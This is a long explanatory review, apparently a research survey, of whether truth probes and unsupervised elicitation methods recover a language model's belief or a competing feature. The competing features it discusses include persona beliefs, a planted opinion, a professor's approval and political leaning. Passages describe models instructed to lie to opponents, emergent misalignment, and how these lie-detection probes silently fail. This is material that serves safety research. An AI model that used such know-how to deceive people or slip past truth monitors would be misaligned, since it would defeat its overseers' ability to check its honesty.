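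Three models, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, answered 1,486 questions both as the ordinary assistant and under a persona prompt such as "You are a staunch flat-earther." The 15 personas came from the real world, fiction and history. To check the default belief, the assistant was asked each question five times, and only questions it answered correctly were kept.

In this first form of the test, a detector can succeed just by recognizing the persona's prompt, because every false answer follows one and no true answer does. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed both answers after the persona's prompt. They built three further tests, in which the false answer has some other property that usually goes with truth:

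- In the likelihood test, earlier examples reward wrong answers, so the model expects another wrong one.
- In the persona's belief test, the prompt describes someone who privately holds a false belief, such as Nora, who thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt leaves the model free to disagree with her.
- In the compliance test, only the wrong answer follows a formatting instruction.

The table gives results for Llama 3.3. Each figure is the probability that a detector scores a random true answer above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0 means the detector scores every false answer above every true one.

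| Detector's training data | Separate prompts | Persona's prompt for both | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus forced opposites | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

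The last row shows the probe that von Klinski and colleagues propose. Its training data includes simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, in both affirmative and negated form. They also added forced opposites, which are questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, such as "No matter the question, always answer with No" before a question whose answer is yes. The model assigns the instructed answer a probability above 99 percent, but the training labels still mark the factually correct answer as honest. This teaches the probe to ignore both how likely an answer is and whether it follows the instruction. A version trained only on cities and Spanish words, with forced opposites, did about equally well, so the gain did not depend on the chemical symbols.

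The proposed probe also worked on the other two models, scoring 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4 when both answers followed the persona's prompt. The probe could therefore still read truth while the model played a persona. Many of the earlier detectors had failed because they tracked something other than truth.

Some probes followed the persona's beliefs instead of the truth. On Gemma 4, a probe trained on plain true and false statements scored 0.001 in the persona's belief test, so it ranked nearly every false belief of people like Nora above the correct answer. Probes trained in the same way scored 0.906 on Gemma 3 and 0.621 on Llama. Training a probe with correct labels on simple facts does not prevent it from following a character's belief, because on those facts the truth and the character's belief are always the same.

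The evidence on the default belief has a similar limitation. Von Klinski and colleagues removed every question that the Assistant got wrong, so the default belief always matched the truth in their data. Their probe may track the facts, the Assistant's usual answer, or what well-informed people accept. Distinguishing these would require questions that the Assistant consistently gets wrong.

The probe did worst on fictional personas in all three models. Its lowest score was 0.693, on Gemma 3, for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that pretraining text describes fictional worlds so fully and consistently that their facts become entangled with facts about the real world. Ying and colleagues found that truth directions also work on statements about *The Lord of the Rings*, which would fit this explanation.

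### Comparing the three studies

The three studies ask whether a truth direction still works when a model takes on a persona, but they differ in most other respects.

| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues | von Klinski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the persona | a conversation of several turns | a prompt, biographical facts or training | a one-sentence prompt |
| Text that the probe reads | "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer | a statement from the user | a full sentence from the model |
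| Comparison | right and wrong answers to one question | falsehoods the persona would accept or reject | right and wrong answers to one question |
| Result | the order reverses on the topic | little movement towards "true" with light methods | the order mostly holds with the proposed probe |

Sturgeon and colleagues repeated the scoring with the statements in the model's own turn, and the results did not change significantly. This makes it less likely that the changes they found were small because the persona does not itself make the statements that the probe reads.

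The contrast between the other two studies is harder to explain, because both tested Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. In both, the questions concerned the persona's own subject, the model gave the persona's false answers, and the final probe had learned to ignore instructions to answer wrongly. So neither the choice of model, nor the subject, nor the change in the model's answers can explain the reversal by itself.

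The choice of questions may explain some of the difference. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly, whereas Gemma was right about only 78 percent of the chakra questions before the conversation began. A model's estimate may be easier to overturn when it starts out less secure.

A probe's results also depend on the position where it reads the activations. Von Klinski and colleagues applied a probe trained on plain statements at the marker that ends the model's turn, instead of at the last word of the statement. This raised its score on Llama from 0.607 to 0.898 when both answers followed the persona's prompt. Lampinen and colleagues read the activations at the word "Yes" or "No", where they may reflect whether that word suits the conversation as well as whether it is true.

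The persona selection model suggests why a conversation may have a different effect from a prompt. A prompt to play a flat-earther gives the Assistant a part to act, whereas many turns of sincere-sounding claims are evidence about what the Assistant is like. This would also explain why openly fictional stories have little effect, and why emergent misalignment, which changes the Assistant without assigning it a part, affects the truth scores more than playing Darwin does. But it fits less well with the argument between two copies of a model, in which the scores reversed from one turn to the next, because a change in the Assistant's character should last longer than that.

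None of the three studies applied the probe with forced opposites to the replayed conversations. If that probe still ranked the right answers higher, the model's activations would still encode its best estimate along a direction that Lampinen and colleagues' probe missed. If its ranking also reversed, the conversation might have changed the estimate itself, and researchers could not rely on any search of those activations to recover the original.

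## Experiments in which another feature is found instead of truth

A model can represent several coherent stances. The most direct way to find out which one a label-free search returns is to run it on questions with known answers and compare the labels it assigns with both those answers and a second, unrelated feature. If the search has found the second feature, its labels match that feature closely and match the correct answers only about half the time.

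### Random words and Alice's opinions

In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues ran several experiments to see whether probes learn features other than truth in practice, as their theorems show is possible. They tested Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, and two versions of the 11-billion-parameter T5, one of them further trained to follow instructions. They ran CCS from 50 random starting points and compared it with the principal-component method and with k-means, which sorts the differences between paired activations into two clusters.

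In the first experiment, half of the film reviews had the word "Banana" added after the answer, and the other half had "Shed". All the label-free methods had classified the unmodified reviews well on Chinchilla, but their accuracy fell to 50 percent when these words were added. The principal-component method and k-means separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. Many CCS probes did so with 100 percent accuracy, while others did not.

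This result is puzzling at first, because both texts in a pair end with the same word. A simple detector for "Banana" would give both texts the same score, which the CCS loss penalizes. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain how the word can still win. Suppose that changing the answer from "negative" to "positive" shifts the activations by u when "Banana" follows and by a slightly different amount v when "Shed" follows. Half the pairs have each word, so subtracting the averages removes (u + v)/2 from every difference. What remains is

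- for "Banana": u − (u + v)/2 = (u − v)/2
- for "Shed": v − (u + v)/2 = −(u − v)/2

The two remainders point in opposite directions, so a probe along u − v separates the reviews by their last word. It also gives opposite scores to the two texts in each pair, as CCS requires. The probe detects a combination of the word and the answer, like the combinations that Marks found in language models.

When the task was to identify the topic of an encyclopedia entry, however, the correct topic was more prominent in Chinchilla than the added word, and the principal-component method and k-means remained accurate. The instruction-tuned T5 was also more resistant to the added word, although some of its CCS probes tracked it.

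Real data rarely contains anything as odd as a stray "Banana", so the second experiment used an opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and said whether she thought the review was positive or negative, which Farquhar and colleagues chose at random. On Chinchilla, the label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but the review's actual sentiment poorly. Stating the opinion once was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla and the original T5, but in the instruction-trained T5 the effect was clear only after several repetitions.

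Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may not have found a representation of Alice's belief. The prompt contains the word "positive" or "negative" once in Alice's opinion and again in the answer. A probe that detected only whether the two words match would produce the same labels.

The third contest avoids this problem because Alice never states an opinion on the text being labelled. Alice identifies the topics of several other encyclopedia entries, and the prompt says that Alice dislikes capitalism and gives a wrong answer whenever the topic is a company. The methods then have to label a new entry. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while doing relatively well on other topics. The principal-component method and k-means mostly gave the right topic, even for companies.

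Even here, the true answer is debatable, because the text to be scored ends with Alice saying "Choice 1" or "Choice 2". The probes that followed Alice were wrong if the question is what the entry is about, but right if it is what Alice would say. They may also have been tracking which ending was more likely.

Laurito and colleagues repeated these experiments on six newer models. The table gives the average accuracy (%) on film reviews for one of them, Mistral-7B.

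| Added to the reviews | CCS | First principal component | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random word | 53 | 51 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion | 56 | 68 | 85 |

The random words were as disruptive as before, but the result for Alice was weaker. Most of the CCS probes on Mistral did little better than guessing about the reviews, yet only a few had learned Alice's opinion. A search can therefore miss the truth without finding the competing feature that the researchers planted. On the other models, Alice's opinion often misled the probes, though less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the company result on any of the three models they tried, because CCS remained accurate. The evidence that a probe can pick up an unstated opinion therefore comes mainly from one model, and from only one of the label-free methods.

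### Mathematics, politics and online comments

In 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested more methods on data closer to real uses. All their contests used the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had to judge each claim without writing out any reasoning first.

The first dataset consists of school mathematics problems from GSM8K, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The model judges whether the first solution is more correct than the second. Canavan and colleagues added one of three features to a solution chosen at random:

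- **Approval:** the prompt adds "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by that solution's answer.
- **Punctuation:** the solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops.
- **Tense:** the solution is in the past or future tense instead of the present.

The other two datasets needed no additions because each item already had more than one label. LIAR contains political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, with one label for whether each statement is correct and another for its political leaning. The two labels are uncorrelated. Civil Comments contains readers' comments from a news site, with labels for several kinds of incivility, such as toxicity and sexual explicitness. The prompt specifies which property the model should judge.

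The methods differ in how much they are told about the task.

| Method | How it produces labels |
|---|---|
| Plain question | asks the model directly |
| Random examples | first shows the model examples with random labels |
| Bootstrapping | shows the model examples with labels from its own earlier rounds |
| Correct examples (ceiling) | shows the model examples with the true labels |
| Random probe | reads the activations along a random direction |
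| CCS | minimizes the loss for consistency and confidence |
| First principal component | takes the direction of greatest difference |
| Easy-to-hard probe | trains with labels on comparisons between numbers |
| Labeled probe (ceiling) | trains with the true labels for the task itself |

Canavan and colleagues also tried ensembles, which combine the scores of many probes, and a probe trained on both the CCS loss and easy labels. They used bootstrapping as a substitute for ICM.

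If a method scores low but the two ceilings are high, the information is there and the method has missed it. If the ceilings are low too, the model may lack the answers or may not represent them in a usable form. The comparison gives the label-free probes an advantage, because the researchers used the correct labels to decide which end of each direction meant "true" and read the activations at the layer where CCS had done best on the unmodified mathematics problems.

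Adding the professor's approval to the mathematics problems lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points compared with the unmodified problems. Adding extra punctuation changed the accuracy of most methods by no more than 5 points, and changing the tense by no more than 2. The professor was right only half the time, so ignoring the remark would not have lowered a method's accuracy.

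On LIAR, every method followed political leaning when the model was asked for it. When the model was instead asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method still matched leaning better than fact. Only the ensembles of principal-component probes matched fact better. They used the same model's activations as the other probes, which suggests that those activations contained information about factual correctness. The easy-to-hard probe followed leaning even though it was trained on true and false statements about numbers.

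The prompt had a similarly weak effect on Civil Comments. With a prompt about sexual explicitness, most methods produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better. Bootstrapping was the exception this time. The experiment mainly tests whether a prompt can direct a search to one concept instead of another, because neither property is a competing account of what is true.

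The exceptions differed between the two datasets. Principal-component ensembles followed the prompt on LIAR but not on Civil Comments, and bootstrapping did the reverse. Someone without correct labels could not have known which method to trust on each dataset.

### Competitors that nobody planted

In these experiments, the researchers knew in advance which feature to check for, but other experiments found features that nobody had planned to test. For example, Schouten and Bloem discovered that CCS was following the pleasantness of events in the COPA dataset. In an appendix, they list how well each of the top five principal components matches the correct answers on nine datasets. On COPA, the first component is right 54 percent of the time and the second 71 percent. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the figures are 49 and 68 percent. They did not identify what the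 first component tracks on RTE, but whatever it is varies more than truth does.

Canavan and colleagues had the same problem when they tested whether label-free methods could detect malicious computer commands. Each item was a sequence of ten commands that carried out an ordinary task, and the malicious sequences also downloaded and ran a harmless imitation of malware. The methods did poorly even when the training set had equal numbers of safe and malicious sequences. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), which summarizes the work, attributes this partly to prominent features such as the length of the answer. The safe and malicious sequences were similar in length, so a probe that tracked length would barely have distinguished them.

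A political stance emerged in another of their experiments, which mixed mathematics solutions with political claims that have no correct answer, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. Ideally a method would give extreme scores to right and wrong solutions and a middling score to every political claim. Canavan and colleagues measured this as

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

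where G is the set of scores for mathematics and X is an equal mixture of the scores for mathematics and politics. A value near 100 percent means that nearly all the variation comes from the mathematics, and the value is 50 percent when both kinds of scores have the same distribution. None of the label-free or easy-to-hard methods reached 60 percent, although some ranked the mathematics solutions well. Bootstrapping ended up marking all the liberal answers as correct. Some other methods had learned to tell mathematics from politics.

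This experiment used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Nobody told the model to take a political side, and the prompt had the same form for both kinds of claim. The result shows that bootstrapping can turn a model's leaning into a confident and uniform set of labels, though it does not show that the method would have found a liberal stance instead of the truth, since the political claims had no true answers.

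The short post *How does an LLM explain it’s unsupervised labelling of TruthfulQA?* gives a more informal example. A language model examined the two groups into which an unsupervised method had sorted TruthfulQA answers. It described one group as factually correct and carefully qualified, and the other as misconceptions and exaggerations. The post concludes that nuanced wording helps to separate the groups, so a search could do well on TruthfulQA without judging truth at all. A language model's description is weak evidence of how the labels came about, but the difficulty is real. Well-informed writers qualify their claims more often, so when a test contrasts their answers with popular myths, picking the more cautious answers will tend to score well, as picking the accurate ones does.

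### Whether salience explains the results

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's approval did more damage than tense because it is more salient to the model. This can only be a hypothesis, because their evidence that approval is more salient is that it did more damage. Salience means ease of discovery, so saying that a search found political leaning because it was more salient only restates the result.

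Salience could explain the result if researchers measured it before running the search. They could use variance, since Laurito and colleagues define a salient feature as a direction along which the data varies a lot. With labels for both features, a researcher could measure how far each one moves the differences between paired activations. Suppose that truth moves them by 1 in either direction and the professor's approval moves them by 2, along perpendicular directions. The variances are 1 and 4, so the principal-component method must find the professor's approval, because it finds the direction of greatest variance. Applying the same prediction to CCS would test the explanation, because CCS also has a consistency term. Bootstrapping would be a harder test, because it does not use the activations.

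For methods that use prompts, a more natural measure is how quickly the model learns each labeling from examples. A researcher could show the model political statements labeled true or false, and separately the same statements labeled by political leaning, and count how many examples it needs in each case before it labels new statements correctly. If it needed two examples for leaning and twenty for truth, one would expect bootstrapping to drift towards leaning, and an experiment could test that prediction.

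Some existing results come close to an independent measure:

- Farquhar and colleagues varied the number of times Alice's opinion appeared from zero to seven. More repetitions made the instruction-trained T5 more likely to follow Alice. The number of repetitions is known before the search begins.
- On nine datasets, Schouten and Bloem compared their label-free scores for each direction with the reliability of CCS. Where one score stood well above the others, CCS gave reliable results. Where the scores were closer together, its accuracy depended more on the random starting point.
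- Canavan and colleagues found the same order of damage across most of their methods, with approval first, punctuation second and tense third. If salience were only a name for whatever one method happens to find, the order could have changed from method to method.

Schouten and Bloem's scores are the best of these, but they measure nearly the same thing that CCS optimizes.

The salience of truth is also distinct from how well a model represents it. Laurito and colleagues asked Mistral-7B to judge claims that included many common misconceptions, using three prompts. The first was a plain question, the second added instructions to read each claim literally and avoid common myths, and the third attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had received those instructions.

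| Method | Plain question | Literal instructions | Professor Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained with labels | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| First principal component | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |

Methods trained with labels identified truth equally well in all three cases. The label-free methods came much closer to matching them when the prompt asked for literal answers, so the prompt must have changed how prominent truth was, not whether the model represented it.

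*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives evidence that probes trained with labels can also find another feature instead of truth. In its task, a model is given a secret bit, either 0 or 1, and should tell the truth to an ally and the opposite to an opponent. A probe trained only on conversations with allies scored near zero as a truth detector in conversations with opponents, where guessing would score 0.5. With allies, the truth and the answer the task calls for are always the same, so the training data could not separate them. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored a perfect 1 at the final layer, which shows that the model still represented the truth. A score far below chance is therefore evidence that a probe has found a particular competing feature, not that the truth is missing.

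### The professor as evidence

The mathematics experiment is open to an explanation that needs no competing feature. In ordinary text, professors are usually right about school mathematics, so a model that is unsure of the answer has good reason to take a professor's word for it. Suppose the model initially gives the first solution a 70 percent chance of being correct, and expects professors to choose correctly between two such solutions 90 percent of the time. If the professor then gives the second solution's answer, the odds on the first become

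(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 0.26

which is a probability of about 21 percent. The model's best estimate has changed, and a search that recovered it perfectly would follow the professor into error. Punctuation and tense provide no such evidence about mathematics. The order of damage could therefore reflect how informative each feature usually is, as well as how salient.

An 8-billion-parameter model is often unsure when it judges a solution without working through it, so a professor's quoted opinion could change its estimate considerably. Choosing the answer by an openly announced coin toss instead of quoting a professor would help to separate this effect from that of the feature itself. The model would have no reason to change its estimate, so any remaining loss of accuracy would be due to the feature.

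This objection does not apply to Farquhar and colleagues' experiment with random words, since the word "Banana" carries no information about a film. It does apply, at least in principle, to their experiment with Alice, because the prompt calls her an expert. But whether a film review is favorable is usually obvious, so a capable model should be able to classify it without Alice's opinion. LIAR falls between these two cases. If a model tends to treat statements from one side of politics as true, political leaning affects its best estimate of the facts, and the search may be correctly recovering that biased estimate.

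### How far the results apply

Most of the datasets in Canavan and colleagues' study are more realistic than a review that ends in "Banana", because developers already know that language models tend to agree with their users and that political bias can affect the models. But the planted remark from a professor and the mixture of school mathematics and political claims are still artificial, as Canavan and colleagues acknowledge.

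The features found in these experiments also differ from human belief, the alternative to truth that matters most in the debate about unsupervised elicitation. A professor's answer appears in the prompt, and political leaning is a property of the statement, whereas a model could compute what humans believe without any reminder in the text. The experiments show that an unsupervised method can find another feature instead of truth in a model that represents both, but not that it would find common belief instead.

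All three contests used one fairly small model, so they cannot show how the outcome depends on the model's size or training. Canavan and colleagues also tested no method that fine-tunes the model. They left out both ICM's search for labels and the fine-tuning on those labels, which produced ICM's best results. Fine-tuning would probably not help if the labels already followed political leaning, but ICM's consistency check might change which labels the search finds. The results may also depend on the choice of layer. Wen and colleagues found that CCS's accuracy varied considerably between layers, but Farquhar and colleagues found that probes on Chinchilla followed Alice at every layer they tested.

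### Why such failures can go unnoticed

Canavan and colleagues had the correct labels, so they could see that their methods had failed. The silent failures they warn about are a danger when there are no such labels, for example when a label-free method has to detect an AI system breaking the law in ways people would not notice.

Real competing features would also be harder to notice than the planted ones. The planted features had no connection with the truth, so following them pushed accuracy towards 50 percent, whereas common belief is usually right. Suppose it is right about 90 of 100 questions, and a user can check only questions whose answers people know well. A probe that followed common belief would pass every check and score 90 percent overall, but it would get the other ten questions wrong, and those are the questions the method is needed for.

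Running the search several times gives some warning that it may find a feature other than truth. In the company experiment, CCS probes that differed only in their random starting points split into two groups, and a user could have seen the disagreement without any labels. But when Alice stated an opinion outright, the split disappeared and the probes tracked Alice's view. Disagreement between runs can reveal that truth and another feature are similarly salient, but if the other feature is much more salient, the runs will agree just as they would if they had found truth.

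Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that they have found truth. On the LIAR dataset, asking the model directly, bootstrapping and CCS all followed political leaning when the question was about fact, even though they work in quite different ways.

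## How the balance changes with model size

A larger model may represent truth more clearly than a smaller one and still give worse results in an unsupervised search, because the features that compete with truth may have become clearer too. In a hypothetical small model, truth contributes a variance of 1 to the differences between paired activations, and political leaning contributes 0.5 along a perpendicular direction. In a larger model, these variances are 4 and 9. If nothing else changes, a probe trained with labels will detect truth more easily in the larger model, but the direction of greatest variance will have switched from truth to political leaning. Most comparisons of model sizes measure only how well a model represents truth. A few also show whether truth is more salient than a competing feature, but that feature is usually much simpler than a set of human beliefs.

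### How well larger models represent truth

Marks and Tegmark compared how Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters represent statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. They plotted the models' activations along the directions of greatest variance. In the smallest model, the statements grouped by superficial features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller". A feature like "the first number is the bigger one" would produce this pattern, since it holds for true "larger" statements and false "smaller" ones. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds of statement separated along a common direction, as one would expect if that direction represented truth.

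The directions were chosen without labels, so this comparison tests how salient truth is as well as whether the models represent it. As the models grew, truth became more salient than the wording of the sentence and the order of the numbers. Neither is a stance anyone could hold, so the result does not show how salient truth would be compared with common belief.

The directions CCS found also had more influence on the answers of larger models. Marks and Tegmark trained CCS on the number comparisons, then shifted activations along its direction while the models judged statements about Spanish words. In the 13-billion-parameter model, this produced 8 percent of the change needed to make the model judge false statements true, and 17 percent of the opposite change. In the largest model, the figures were 57 and 102 percent. A direction computed from labeled averages of the same number comparisons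 improved too, from 26 and 53 percent to 66 and 103 percent. Much of the gain therefore probably came from the larger model using one direction for both kinds of statement, which would help any method.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether truth has the same direction in affirmative and negated statements. They trained four kinds of probe on labeled affirmative statements about a topic, such as cities or chemical symbols, then tested the probes on the negations of those statements. A probe passed if it ranked a random true statement above a random false one more than half the time, which is a lenient standard.

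| Model | Topics passed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained as an assistant | 6 |

Llama 3.1 8B did as well as the larger but older Llama 2 13B, so the result depends on general capability as well as number of parameters. Bao and colleagues attribute failures on negated statements mainly to the models, because the four kinds of probe gave almost the same results on the more capable models. Levinstein and Herrmann had attributed these failures to the probes.

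If Bürger and colleagues' two-direction account holds for these models, a probe trained on affirmative statements passes the negation test only when the general truth direction is stronger than the direction for whether the words belong together. On most topics, then, truth had become stronger than word association in the more capable models.

In larger models, more directions influence the answer. Yu and colleagues could switch the answers of all five models they tested by removing a single direction. When they instead removed random mixtures of five perpendicular directions, the answer switched at least 97 percent of the time in the models with 7, 9 and 14 billion parameters, but only 65 percent of the time in a Qwen model with 3 billion and 27 percent in a Gemma model with 2 billion. They did not test these directions against a competing feature, and the effect on an unsupervised search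 is unclear. More directions give the search more chances to find truth, but they may also divide truth's variance so that no single direction stands out.

Wen and colleagues' comparison on TruthfulQA comes closest to testing truth against human error. ICM fell moderately short of training on correct labels with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and almost matched it with the 70-billion-parameter one. Each result is measured against the same model trained on correct labels, so the larger model's greater knowledge does not fully explain why the gap narrowed. ICM apparently also became better at choosing true answers over popular misconceptions. But the comparison includes only two model sizes, and informed opinion, rather than truth, could have become more salient.

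### Whether rival stances grow too

Lampinen and colleagues replayed their conversations about consciousness and chakras to three sizes of Gemma 3. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the factuality scores for questions on the conversation's topic reversed. They reversed somewhat less strongly in the 12-billion model and hardly changed in the 4-billion model. The researchers point out that the smallest model may simply have been worse at following a long conversation.

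A small model can also appear stable because it did not clearly separate right answers from wrong ones to begin with. Lampinen and colleagues wanted to repeat the experiment on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3, but it answered only 52 percent of the consciousness questions correctly before any conversation, so they could not measure a reversal.

This comparison is relevant to rival stances because the probe's scores followed the role the model was playing instead of the truth. But the 27-billion-parameter model separated right answers from wrong ones well when asked plain questions, so the comparison does not show that truth is less salient in larger models in general. Larger models may both represent truth more clearly when nothing comes before the question and adapt more thoroughly to a role. If so, the result of a search would depend more on the context as models grow.

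Sturgeon and colleagues' results suggest something similar. The table compares how far false claims moved towards "true" in two models, using the same rescaled scores as before.

| Training | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 0.089 |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 0.15 |

The truth scores of Llama, the larger model, moved further than Qwen's in every row. After Open Character Training, Llama also defended the persona's false claims more often than Qwen did (62 percent of the time against 42 percent). After training on in-character answers alone, it defended them slightly less often (14 percent against 17 percent). More frequent misbehavior cannot explain Llama's larger shift in truth scores. The misaligned Llama model gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions less often than the misaligned Qwen model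 (6 percent against 10 percent), but its truth scores moved almost twice as far.

However, the two models come from different companies and were trained differently, so one comparison between them cannot isolate the effect of size. The gap in the first row is also tiny. Krestnikov's small mathematics models avoid the problem of comparing different families, and size made little difference among them, since none of the four sizes favored the truth over a single false rule.

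None of these comparisons measures which stance an unsupervised search finds in a 2026 frontier model. The Llama and Gemma models are much weaker, and outside researchers can generally examine activations only in models with public weights.

### Models beyond human level

A trend measured on weaker models could be misleading if Collin Burns was right that the models of 2022 represented little more than what a person would say is true, and that only later models would add their own estimate. In a model with only the first feature, a search for truth will return that feature, which will appear to be truth because it matches the correct answers on questions that people can judge. Once a model has both features, they differ only where people are wrong, and the search could return either.

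On this view, greater size is both necessary and risky. A model has to know more than humans before there is any superhuman estimate to recover, but from then on, human belief is a separate feature that could be mistaken for truth. Burns did not expect many other such features. On an ordinary question, it might help a model to represent whether the answer is true and whether people would think so, but it would hardly help to represent whether Bill Gates in particular would think so, unless the prompt asked.

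The two features may not become equally prominent. Knowing what the writer believes helps a model predict almost every page of text. The model's own estimate of the truth helps further only where it differs from the writer's belief and the text still follows the truth, as when an article reports an event that surprised everyone. Christiano and colleagues' worst-case argument about the growing dictionary also suggests this.

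### Imitating a weaker supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied whether a strong model copies the mistakes in its training labels, using a small language model instead of a human to supply the labels. They trained the small model, the supervisor, on correct labels, then used its imperfect predictions to train a larger model, the student. The experiment shows whether a strong model learns the intended concept or its supervisor's version of it, although it is not unsupervised elicitation.

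They measured success as

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the larger model when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that reproduced every mistake would recover nothing.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. Larger students recovered more of the gap on 22 language tasks, often over half, but less of it on chess puzzles. When predicting which of ChatGPT's responses people prefer, students of all sizes usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

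Larger students also agreed with their supervisors less often, especially where the supervisors were wrong. This is surprising because training rewarded students for reproducing their supervisors' labels, and larger students had more capacity to do so. Another result suggests that the intended concept becomes more accessible with size. On seven of the language tasks, most models did poorly when given only five correctly labeled examples in a prompt, but the largest came close to what fine-tuning achieved.

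Students still imitated their supervisors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at peak accuracy would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues then added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confident predictions even when they contradict the supervisor. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25 to nearly 80 percent, and students copied fewer mistakes.

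The trend towards less imitation may not hold for human supervisors. Pretraining teaches language models to predict what people write, including their mistakes, but it had not taught the students to predict a small model's mistakes. Larger models predict human writing better, so human errors should become easier to imitate as models grow, even if a small model's errors become harder. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues call this problem "imitation saliency" and warn that it may have made their results too optimistic. Their initial experiments with artificial errors support the concern, since students generalized better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate.

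They add that pretraining text probably contained many questions like those in the tests, along with good answers. Knowledge that no person has would not appear there, so it might be harder to elicit. Both differences also matter for unsupervised elicitation, because removing the supervisor does not make superhuman knowledge more accessible or human error less familiar to the model.

### The reversed trend on TruthfulQA

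*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the first well-known evidence on model size and human error, found that the largest models were generally the least truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17 percent less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a description of mirrors, while the largest gave the answer that you get seven years of bad luck.

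Lin and colleagues call an answer like the second an imitative falsehood, a false answer that is highly likely given the training text. A larger model fits that text better, so it should make fewer mistakes from ignorance and more of this kind. Larger models did better on control questions with the same form but no misconception, as this explanation predicts. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), which collects tasks on which larger models do worse, classifies the increase in imitative falsehoods as unwanted imitation.

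The scoring and the choice of questions may have exaggerated the trend. An answer such as "No comment" counted as truthful, and smaller models gave less informative answers. Lin and colleagues also tested early versions of the questions on the largest GPT-3 and removed those it consistently got right, which put that model at a disadvantage. But these choices do not fully explain the trend, because it also appeared in GPT-Neo/J on a multiple-choice version, where a model cannot avoid the question.

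The trend later reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) reports that the most capable models now often score highest, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably close to human performance. Part of the improvement comes from training models as assistants, since pretrained models score well below assistants of similar general ability. But pretrained models also seem to improve with size, so assistant training does not explain the whole reversal. Evans and colleagues are unsure how closely truthfulness follows capability when pretrained models write their own answers.

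Clues in the answer choices can also raise multiple-choice scores. According to *Gaming TruthfulQA*, a simple decision tree can reach 79.6 percent on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Evans and colleagues made a version with one true and one false answer to reduce such clues. *Judging by the Cover* reports 68.9 percent on two-choice TruthfulQA, also without seeing the questions, using six surface features that include length, hedging and the number of negations. Larger models may therefore score higher partly because they are better at using such clues. However, Evans and colleagues found little sign that models had used the clues in the original version, since nearly all of them did better on the version designed to reduce them.

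TruthfulQA results over time refute the simple prediction that models will repeat popular misconceptions more often as they grow. They don't show whether models will repeat expert opinion when the experts are wrong, because the benchmark takes its correct answers from reliable published sources.

### One thousand questions

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and expert consensus is right on 950 of them. A search that always returns the consensus answer scores 95 percent. A search that returns the true answer, with random errors on 5 percent of questions, scores about the same. On the 50 questions where the consensus is wrong, the first scores zero and the second about 95 percent.

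The two sets of answers disagree on about 95 questions. The search for truth has made a random error on about half of these, and the consensus is wrong on the rest. Even someone who looked up all 95 correct answers could not tell which set is better by counting errors, and could distinguish the two searches only by the pattern of their errors.

The same example shows what to look for as models grow. Suppose a larger model makes fewer random errors, whichever of the two it reports. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

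| Random errors | Consensus, all 1,000 | Truth, all 1,000 | Consensus, the 50 | Truth, the 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 77 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% | 90.5 | 95 | 5 | 95 |
| 0% | 95 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

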